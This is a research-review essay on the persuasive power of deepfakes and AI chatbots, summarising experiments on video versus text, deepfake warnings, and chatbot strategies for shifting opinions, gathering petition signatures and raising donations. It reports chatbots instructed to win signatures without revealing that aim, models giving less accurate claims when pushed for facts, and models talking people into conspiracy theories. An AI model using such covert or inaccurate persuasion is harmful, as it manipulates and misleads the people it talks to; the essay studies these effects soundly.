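Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether video does more harm than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fakes suggesting a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations, but the text-only versions did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the damage.

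By contrast, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found that homemade deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. A student made the deepfakes, and their targets included the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*. The deepfakes created false memories among the 443 participants and in some cases lowered their stated intention to vote for the targeted politician by up to 20%. That figure is the largest of several from a small sample, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

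*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, describes two more experiments in which people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text. Fake video has an advantage over text in only some experiments. The experiments used different politicians, scandals and software, so we can't yet tell which of these explains the mixed results.

### Viewers who know that the video is fake

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact checks did not fully repair the harm.

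Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested what happens when viewers get a warning before they watch. In their first two experiments, people saw what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, sitting in a bar and admitting he had taken a bribe. In one version an actor played Carter, and in another the researchers used software to replace the actor's face. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine drowned out his confession.

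Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. These are the averages from the second experiment, in which the control group averaged −0.29:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Unedited video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
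| A statement that this video was a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning lowered the average by 1.52 points, removing about 63% of the deepfake's 2.43-point effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

For the third experiment, the researchers trained generative AI software on three minutes of footage of an actor, then used it to make a video from scratch of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Without a warning, 88% of those who saw the AI version believed the confession because of the video, compared with 83% of those who saw the real actor. With a specific warning, 56% still believed the AI version.

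The participants were judging fictional people and had little else to go on, so someone might reasonably have treated the confession as a clue to how the story was supposed to end. This would not justify relying on a video known to be fake in real life. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. Their experiments also didn't include a written version of the confession, so the results don't show that video is harder to disregard than text. In Musolff and colleagues' experiment, false company reports, which were paragraphs of text, also kept some influence after a correction.

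Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with a larger sample. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then saw an AI-generated podcast clip in which a witness accuses a local politician of being the driver. A warning lowered judgements of his guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the clip.

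The researchers also varied the witness's accent. British participants trusted an Indian accent slightly more, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. Spearing and colleagues suggest that listeners notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when it has a familiar accent, but their evidence is tentative.

Other features of a voice may matter even less for political persuasion. In *The Sound of Persuasion* (2026), AI callers argued about politics by phone with 4,300 people. All the callers used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave them male or female voices. The voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion, although callers with female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Because every participant heard a voice, the experiment can't show whether speech persuades better than text.

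Warnings also seem to work differently on arguments. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports on written messages that moved people's views of policies by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Nearly 95% of participants believed a label that attributed the message to AI, but messages with that label were only about one point less persuasive than messages labelled as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because an argument for a policy is no worse if software wrote it, whereas a fabricated confession is worthless as evidence.

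### What better generators change

The finding that deepfakes are no more credible than text is the one most likely to be out of date. In 2020, Barari and colleagues needed industry partners to make their deepfakes. Four years later, Clark and Lewandowsky made a deepfake confession from three minutes of footage, and it convinced unwarned viewers about as often as a real actor did. If flaws made the older deepfakes less credible, current ones should be more credible, and viewers may also detect them less often than Barari and colleagues found.

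Their finding about sensational events should last longer. People who doubted that Trump had resigned could rely on what they knew about the world, and more realistic video doesn't change that. Such knowledge protects people less in a fast-moving crisis, when they have little reliable information to compare a video with.

More realistic generated video is also unlikely to make the small effect on political attitudes much larger. Wittenberg and colleagues used real footage, so a perfect imitation of one of their ads should persuade about as well as the ad did, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation better than its transcript. Generators could still increase the effect by showing events that no camera recorded, or by producing hundreds of versions of an ad so that a campaign can test them and use the best. The experiments on single clips provide no evidence about either.

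Real video may be losing some credibility. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in 2021, when viewers had less reason to suspect that a clip was fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the perceived guilt of the man in the unedited video from 2.18 to 1.49, though it did not make people more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such general warnings.

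Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Even without a politician's denial, voters may doubt real footage that makes their own party look bad. When Barari and colleagues showed people real footage of Barack Obama appearing to suggest a post-election deal with Russia's president, 50% of Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats.

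### Three fakes in circulation

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky describe it as a near miss, because the quality was too poor to fool many people. We can't learn from this case how Ukrainians would have responded to a convincing version.

A recording from Sudan provides some evidence about reactions. On 15 March 2024, Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted what he said was a conversation between General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, and a deputy. Gould accused the general of orchestrating an attack on civilians and ordering soldiers to occupy their homes. Sudanese fact-checkers later concluded that AI had generated the recording.

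*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses the 106 most-liked comments under the post. Most commenters distrusted the recording, mainly because it conflicted with their political views rather than because they could tell it was artificial. Some thought it was genuine but rejected Gould's account of what it meant, and explained it in a way that fitted their existing beliefs.

So people outside the laboratory can also believe something without changing their attitude. But the most-liked comments come from people who care enough to write and who say what other users want to hear. A reader who changed their mind about the general without commenting would not appear among them.

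The AI-made videos of crying soldiers are more emotional and had much larger audiences, but we don't know whether they changed anyone's view of the war.

An experiment would probably find only a small average change, given that professional ads arguing openly for a policy shifted people's views by about 4 points. A soldier who sobs that he doesn't want to die isn't arguing for any particular policy, so viewers could draw opposite conclusions from him, as politicians did from Alan Kurdi's death.

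In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI systems show in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. These three cases are consistent with that but are weak support for it, because view counts and samples of comments would look much the same whether a fake had shifted opinion by 2 points or not at all.

### Harms that need only belief

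A convincing version of the Zelensky video could have been dangerous without changing anyone's opinion of the war. Ukrainian soldiers already took orders from their government, so the video would only have had to convince some of them, perhaps for an hour, that their president had told them to stop fighting.

The same is true of a robocall that 20,000 people in New Hampshire received before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. A fake Joe Biden encouraged them to skip the vote. A Biden supporter who believed the call might have stayed home without becoming any less loyal. Voice-cloning fraud works the same way, because a parent who believes their child is in trouble already wants to help. In all these cases, the fake gives a false fact to someone who already has a motive to act on it.

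Believing that an event happened may help persuade someone to support a different policy on war or immigration, but it is only a small part of the process. The viewer also has to see the event as a reason to change their mind, give it more weight than everything else they know and care about, and keep the new opinion long enough to act on it. Many people believed that the photograph of Alan Kurdi was real and still disagreed about refugee policy.

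Attacks on a politician's reputation fall somewhere in between. Most voters already object to bribery, so a voter who believes that a candidate took a bribe doesn't need much more persuading. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, people who had seen the deepfake with a warning rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable for public office than the control group did. Carter was fictional, and they knew almost nothing else about him. A fake scandal about Warren, a well-known senator, did her no more harm than an ordinary attack ad. Unknown local candidates may therefore be more vulnerable than famous ones.

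The two kinds of effect can differ greatly in size. Carter's fake confession, shown without a warning, raised judgements of his guilt by 2.43 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations if individual ratings varied as much as they did in the third experiment. That is ten times the effect of Wittenberg and colleagues' political ads on agreement. Much of the gap exists because nobody had an opinion about Carter beforehand, whereas people have heard about the minimum wage for years. But someone who receives a fake evacuation order or a fake call from a relative may also have nothing to compare it with.

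For this reason, the small effect of video on policy opinions is poor evidence that fake emergency messages are harmless. High rates of belief in deepfakes are also poor evidence that deepfakes are changing people's politics. Corrections have less time to work against some fakes than others. A fact check the next day may still limit the damage to a candidate's reputation, but it comes too late for someone who skipped a primary because of a fake call.

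## Language models that tell stories and language models that give facts

Unlike a video, which gives every viewer the same message, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Its operator can also tell it to argue with stories or with facts. Researchers can assign these instructions at random to compare the two approaches across thousands of people and hundreds of political issues.

In December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest comparison of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science*. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive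 conversation.

### Eight instructions for a chatbot

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. The storytelling instruction, as Hackenburg and colleagues summarise it, was to use personal experiences and compelling narratives. The information instruction was to give lots of high-quality facts and evidence.

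They also measured each conversation's information density, the number of fact-checkable claims it contained. A language model counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the bare instruction, all experiments (points) | The same, third experiment only | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
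|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
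| Be as persuasive as possible (bare instruction) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Models with the information instruction moved attitudes by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and models with the bare instruction moved them by 8.3. Asking for stories added nothing to the effect of the bare instruction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, so even a half-point average benefit from storytelling is unlikely.

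A chatbot told to tell stories still moved people by about 8 points, roughly twice the 4 points estimated for a professional political ad, although the two studies differed in many ways. Storytelling did no better than letting the model choose its own approach, and about 2.3 points worse than asking it for facts.

Storytelling may work better for some models or issues than for others, which the average would not show. In one large set of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, storytelling did 0.75 points better than the bare instruction, and in the third experiment it did 0.80 points worse. Neither result is reliable alone, but the two estimates differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce.

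### Does the number of claims explain the difference?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information instruction won because it led models to pack more claims into each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). If every claim really added that much, we could predict how well an instruction would do:

expected gain over the bare instruction = 0.30 × additional claims

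In the third experiment, the information instruction produced about 17.5 more claims than the bare instruction. The predicted gain was 5.2 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. In the earlier conversations with GPT-4o, the information instruction produced only 6.4 more claims and gained 2.65 points, more than the predicted 1.9. The twentieth claim in a conversation probably adds much less than the fifth.

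The kind of claim seems to matter too. Models told to show that other people agree made almost as many claims as models told to argue like politicians, but were about 2 points less persuasive. Perhaps learning that most voters support a policy gives people less reason to support it than learning what it would do. The storytelling models made more claims than models given only the basic instruction, but were no more persuasive.

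The overall correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions to compare, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, or from very weak to nearly perfect. When the researchers instead used how strongly participants agreed that they had "learned a lot", the correlation was 0.90, with a narrower interval of 0.55 to 1.00. This measure avoids the problem of counting claims, but people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

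Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. The researchers count the added claims in favour of their explanation. But at 0.30 points each, those claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the chosen replies must have been better in some other way.

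Longer messages also tend to contain more claims. A reader may be impressed by how thorough a message looks without taking in any particular fact, and these experiments cannot easily separate that effect from the effect of the facts themselves.

### What the instructions leave mixed together

The experiments compare chatbots given different instructions, rather than messages matched to make the same case. A storytelling chatbot uses words on character and plot that another chatbot could use for more arguments. Facts can also be vivid, as when a model describes what a hospital's waiting list means for one patient. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations and found that models mostly used their assigned strategy, but the check didn't measure how vivid the conversations were.

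A more basic problem with asking a machine for personal experiences is that it has none. The consent form told participants they might be talking to an AI, so a chatbot's memories of its childhood could have sounded false. When Kalla and Broockman's canvassers told stories about immigrants, voters knew a person was speaking.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comparing AI with human persuaders, provides some evidence on human storytellers. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was human. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. This is weak evidence about stories because the persuaders chose their own approach and the 71% figure also covers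 two other techniques. But it doesn't support the idea that stories work well in written chats as long as a person tells them.

The poor result for listening first also fits Broockman and Kalla's video calls, in which good listening did not make the calls more persuasive. In a short conversation, a chatbot that uses its first few messages to ask questions has fewer left to make its argument.

### Champion debaters and a slower AI

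In the 2026 experiments, every model arguing about policy had the information instruction. The models' opponents included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

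Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

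The slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7 points. If the AI had been persuading people through warmth, we would expect the ratings for understanding and enjoyment to have fallen more than the other two.

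However, the limit reduced everything the AI could write, so a chatbot that told long, absorbing stories would presumably also have been less persuasive if it had to stop after 50 words. The researchers addressed the question of length better in an analysis that included both the number of words and the number of claims. Claims were more closely associated with persuasion. This is still a correlation, but it makes length alone a less likely explanation for the result.

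The tie also counts against the idea that only the number of claims matters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they were making fewer than five even after coaching. The slower AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either the debaters chose their claims well, or something else about them made up for making fewer claims.

### Does asking for facts help every model?

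Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same information instruction on newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they measured how much a conversation increased the share of people on the chatbot's side about two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants.

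| Model | Bare instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | +3.3 |
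| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | −9.4 |

The researchers found no overall advantage for the information instruction. They conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The harm to GPT is fairly convincing, because it was large and appeared in two successive models. It is less clear that the instruction helped any model, because the gains were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Newer models may already offer plenty of facts without being asked. In the *Science* experiments, the average number of claims under the bare instruction rose from 1.6 in the first experiment's GPT-4o conversations to 4.3 in the third experiment, which used newer models. If that trend continued, the instruction to give facts would have added less. This could explain why the benefit disappeared but not why GPT got worse.

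To look for other explanations, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Urging the person to act, for instance by calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the bare instruction. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest such action once the person has started to agree, so the persuasion may have come first. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

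This is evidence against the rule that more facts always persuade better, but it isn't evidence for stories, since neither experiment included an instruction to tell them. One result also counts against vivid media. In the first experiment, a short video of a human advocate raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while text-only chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots had much more time and could reply to objections, so this doesn't show that text persuades better than video when the message is the same.

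Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts another way in their 2025 experiments on AI conversations with voters. They barred the AI from using facts, and concluded that facts and evidence made it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that a model barred from using facts may simply argue badly. This objection is reasonable because almost any political argument needs some facts, and a chatbot that has to avoid them could sound evasive.

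Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that fact-filled conversations with an AI also reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. But in 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can talk people into believing conspiracy theories, so these conversations can persuade even when the conclusion is false.

Research on single written messages agrees with the *Science* study. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites Bai and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that emotional messages from language models appear less persuasive than logical ones. Bai and colleagues also compared AI messages with human ones, but Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that the human messages came from non-experts recruited online, who may write poorly.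 The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how AI would do against a skilled human storyteller.

### Persuasive facts that are wrong

A language model fact-checked the claims in the *Science* experiments and rated 81% of them accurate. Instructing the persuading models to give information made their claims less accurate, especially those of the most persuasive models.

| Model (third experiment) | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, information instruction |
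|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. A model trying to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones and starts to include bad ones.

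In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. People who would be suspicious of a tearful video may not suspect a false statistic in a calm paragraph.

### Emotional rewriting and bad arguments

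So far, the evidence gives emotional content little credit for changing attitudes. It could still do harm by making people reason less carefully, and Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, found signs of this. (This is a different team from the one that tested the information instruction.)

The researchers started with 200 short arguments from educational websites about logical fallacies. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people are keeping them. Four language models then rewrote the arguments to arouse an emotion, by adding a personal story or a mental image, or by swapping in loaded words. The ferret argument, for example, gained a sentence about the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. Three people read each of the resulting 1,000 arguments, chose which of five fallacies it contained,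 if any, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

| | Original arguments | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people judged fallacious | about 91% | about 86% |
| Accuracy in naming the fallacy (F1 score, 0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Convincingness | | 0.04 SD higher |

People's F1 score, which combines how many examples of each fallacy they caught with how often their labels were right, fell by 14.5%. Most people still noticed that something was wrong but had more trouble identifying the fallacy. Loaded words lowered performance the most for three of the four models, perhaps because they are scattered through the argument, while a story or an image usually just adds a sentence to the original.

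Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. In an earlier check, the models preserved the original fallacy in 89% of cases. When they changed it, a person who correctly identified the new fallacy would have been marked wrong. The researchers dropped a fourth technique, "vivid language", because it often disrupted the argument's reasoning. That was sensible, but it removed the technique closest to what the older vividness experiments tested.

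The emotional versions were barely more convincing than the originals. Stories did best, scoring about 0.13 standard deviations higher, while loaded words did slightly worse. But the arguments were textbook examples of bad reasoning, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible score. Emotional framing might have more effect on arguments people were already inclined to accept.

People reported feeling an emotion in only about half of their judgements. They were worse at naming the fallacy when they felt fear or sadness (F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.34) than when they felt no emotion (0.44), but better when they felt enjoyment (0.53). The researchers couldn't assign these feelings at random, so the arguments that frightened people may have been harder to judge.

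An experiment by Marusich and colleagues found less damage. They asked 320 people to predict things such as whether a student had passed a course, with the help of an AI's prediction. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's predictions, but explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With about 80 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

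### What is left after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from their first experiment again a month later. They had also shown some participants a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of having them hold a conversation.

| | At once | A month later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, first set | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, second set | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
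| 200-word message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

An effect of 3 or 4 points after a month is large for political persuasion and suggests that people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But by then the conversation had lost nearly all of its early advantage over the short message. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

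These results cover either all eight instructions together or only the information instruction, so they don't show whether the effects of stories fade more slowly. In the product-review experiment, the effect of statistics faded much faster than the effect of stories. If political opinions depend on memory in the same way, even a much smaller difference could change the ranking here. If facts kept 36% of their initial 10.6-point effect, 3.8 points would remain. Stories, which start at 8.3 points, would match that if they kept 46% of their effect.

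## Chatbots that ask for signatures and donations

A chatbot can ask for a signature or a donation before the conversation ends, so a campaign can get one without changing anyone's opinion for long. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two preregistered experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 UK adults in total. Chatbots urged people to sign real petitions, and the researchers counted how many did.

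The petitions called for changes such as electoral reform, limits on facial recognition and better treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition, then exchanged messages with a language model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by opening a separate site, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

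| Effect of the conversation compared with the control chat | 2025 (8,000 people) | 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the organisation behind the petition | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks made to earn money for the organisation (maximum 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

These are large effects for a short chat. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassing. Many had smaller effects, though the studies varied a lot.

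The conversations seem to have had less effect when the action was more demanding. Participants in 2025 gave only about 8p more from bonuses of 50p to £4. The result for the tedious clicking task was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

The 2026 experiment used newer models, different instructions and two new petitions, any of which could have contributed to the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. The instruction to give facts about the issue appeared in both years, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2, so better instructions probably explain only part of the increase.

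### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In 2026 the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies and tested each on about 1,000 people. The strategy closest to a vivid message was "Emotional Activation", in which they told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, asking people to take someone else's perspective, and presenting the issue as an injustice.

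| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ("Mega") | Use any of the seven strategies below, or none | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation Intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment Escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional Activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
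| Identity Labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
| Anticipated Regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
| Information about impact | Show what individual actions achieve | between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

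The researchers plot the four middle results without printing the numbers, but these must fall between the results ranked just above and just below them. Since the average across all eight strategies was 19.7 points, these four must have averaged about 19.

The emotional chatbot's advantage in signatures over the one that gave facts about the issue was at most 4.4 points. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a difference between two strategies is roughly 4 points, so even a 4.4-point advantage would be barely distinguishable from chance. The combined strategy's 7.5-point lead over issue information is well outside that margin, but its 2.5-point lead over making a plan is within it.

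The choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation. Issue information, the least effective strategy, still had about two-thirds of the effect of the combined strategy.

The strategies differed far more in their effects on attitudes. Their effects on support for the petition, including that of Emotional Activation, ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, with an average of 0.15, and some were too small to distinguish from zero. Issue information was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, as in the earlier chatbot experiments. But it was the least effective of the eight at getting people to sign, so those experiments would have been a poor guide for designing a petition drive.

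### How strong is the evidence for a split?

The conditions' effects on support for the petition were only weakly correlated with their effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the 2025 experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in 2026.

Neither correlation rules out a relationship. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for 15 conditions and from −0.60 to 0.79 for eight, so a fairly strong positive correlation would fit both. Chance errors in the estimates also push a correlation towards zero, and each condition in 2025 had only about 430 people. If every strategy has roughly the same effect on signing, there is also little variation for attitudes to predict.

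These correlations also compare conditions, not individual people. Within each condition, the people whose opinions changed most may still have been the most likely to sign, so the result doesn't mean that changing someone's mind has no effect on what they do.

The results for the information instruction are better evidence of a split, because the researchers assigned it at random to many people. In 2025 it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of 200 other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost equal, at about 12 and 13 points. In 2026 it raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the other seven strategies together. The 4-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 3 points.

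People's reports of how much they learned support the same conclusion. In 2025, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). Even with only 15 conditions, the intervals around these two correlations do not overlap. The correlations were almost the same in the 2026 experiment (0.85 and −0.16).

These results are fairly good evidence that facts about an issue are better at changing opinions than at getting signatures. They are much weaker evidence that, in general, effects on attitudes don't help predict effects on behaviour.

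### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. For example, a canvasser who talks a Conservative into voting Labour is persuading, while one who reminds a Labour supporter to vote is mobilising.

The chatbots seem to have changed attitudes mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who did. The researchers counted people as prior supporters if they had rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale.

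This could explain why the two effects differed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of two chatbots talks to 60 sceptics and 40 supporters. The first gives facts that move every sceptic up by half a point on the seven-point scale, and gets ten more supporters to sign. The second changes no opinions but gets 18 more supporters to sign. The first raises average agreement by 0.3 points, but the second collects nearly twice as many extra signatures. The rise in agreement comes entirely from sceptics, who still won't sign after moving from, say, 2 to 2.5. The extra signatures come from supporters, who may already be at 7, the top of the scale, without having got round to signing anything.

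People who already agree strongly have little room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the pattern for attitudes. They describe these analyses as exploratory, and they could not assign people to be supporters or sceptics. Supporters may differ in other ways, such as how willing they are to give an organisation their email address.

Mobilisation could also explain why issue information was least effective at getting people to sign. Someone who already opposes facial recognition may not need another reason to oppose it. They are more likely to need a plan to sign now, or a reminder that they care about privacy.

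### Why this doesn't show that emotion drives action

The results for signing don't support the idea that feelings get people to act, even if facts change minds. Emotional Activation worked, but it ranked below making a plan and building up a commitment, neither of which depends on vivid content. The data also don't show whether it did better than facts about the issue.

The instruction seems to have worked as intended. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they experienced seven psychological mechanisms, one for each single strategy. In general, each strategy scored highest on the mechanism it was designed to trigger. So the modest ranking of Emotional Activation probably isn't due to models ignoring the instruction and writing dry messages.

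Under all eight strategies, the chatbot knew which petition it was promoting and tried to get a signature, while the control chatbot talked about something else. People in the control group could sign the same petition, but they hadn't spent seven minutes discussing it. Even the weakest strategy had a 16-point effect, and much of that may come from hearing about the cause and getting a direct request. Some participants may also have signed because they sensed that the study wanted them to, although having to give their name and email address would have put some of them off.

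Emotional Activation combines imagery, perspective-taking and talk of injustice. The emotional and factual conversations probably also gave people different information, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of vividness.

We also can't tell from the combined strategy's success whether emotional appeals helped. The model could use them or avoid them, and people afterwards reported relatively high levels of nearly every mechanism. Emotion may have contributed, or the model may have done well because it could adapt to each person.

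Evidence on emotional appeals in real petitions is mixed. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, 2025) analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed outrage got more likes and reposts, which were associated with more signatures. But after controlling for sharing, outrage was associated with fewer signatures. Posts about people's power to change things, their group identity or helping others were not shared more, but their petitions had more signatures. These are correlations, and petitions that provoke outrage may differ from others in what they ask for. Still, they are consistent with the chatbot results, in which several less emotional appeals did as well as outrage or better.

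### Raising money for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, ended their comparison of AI and human persuaders with a donation experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Participants had a text conversation of about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

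People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than a control group that had chatted about something else. That was more than three times the extra 6.6p given by people who talked to a canvasser.

That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero. An earlier version of the paper estimated the effects at 17.2p for the AI and 6.4p for the canvassers, with a 95% interval for the canvassers from zero to 12.8p. The evidence that the AI raised more is much stronger. In that earlier analysis, it raised 10.8p more than the canvassers, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

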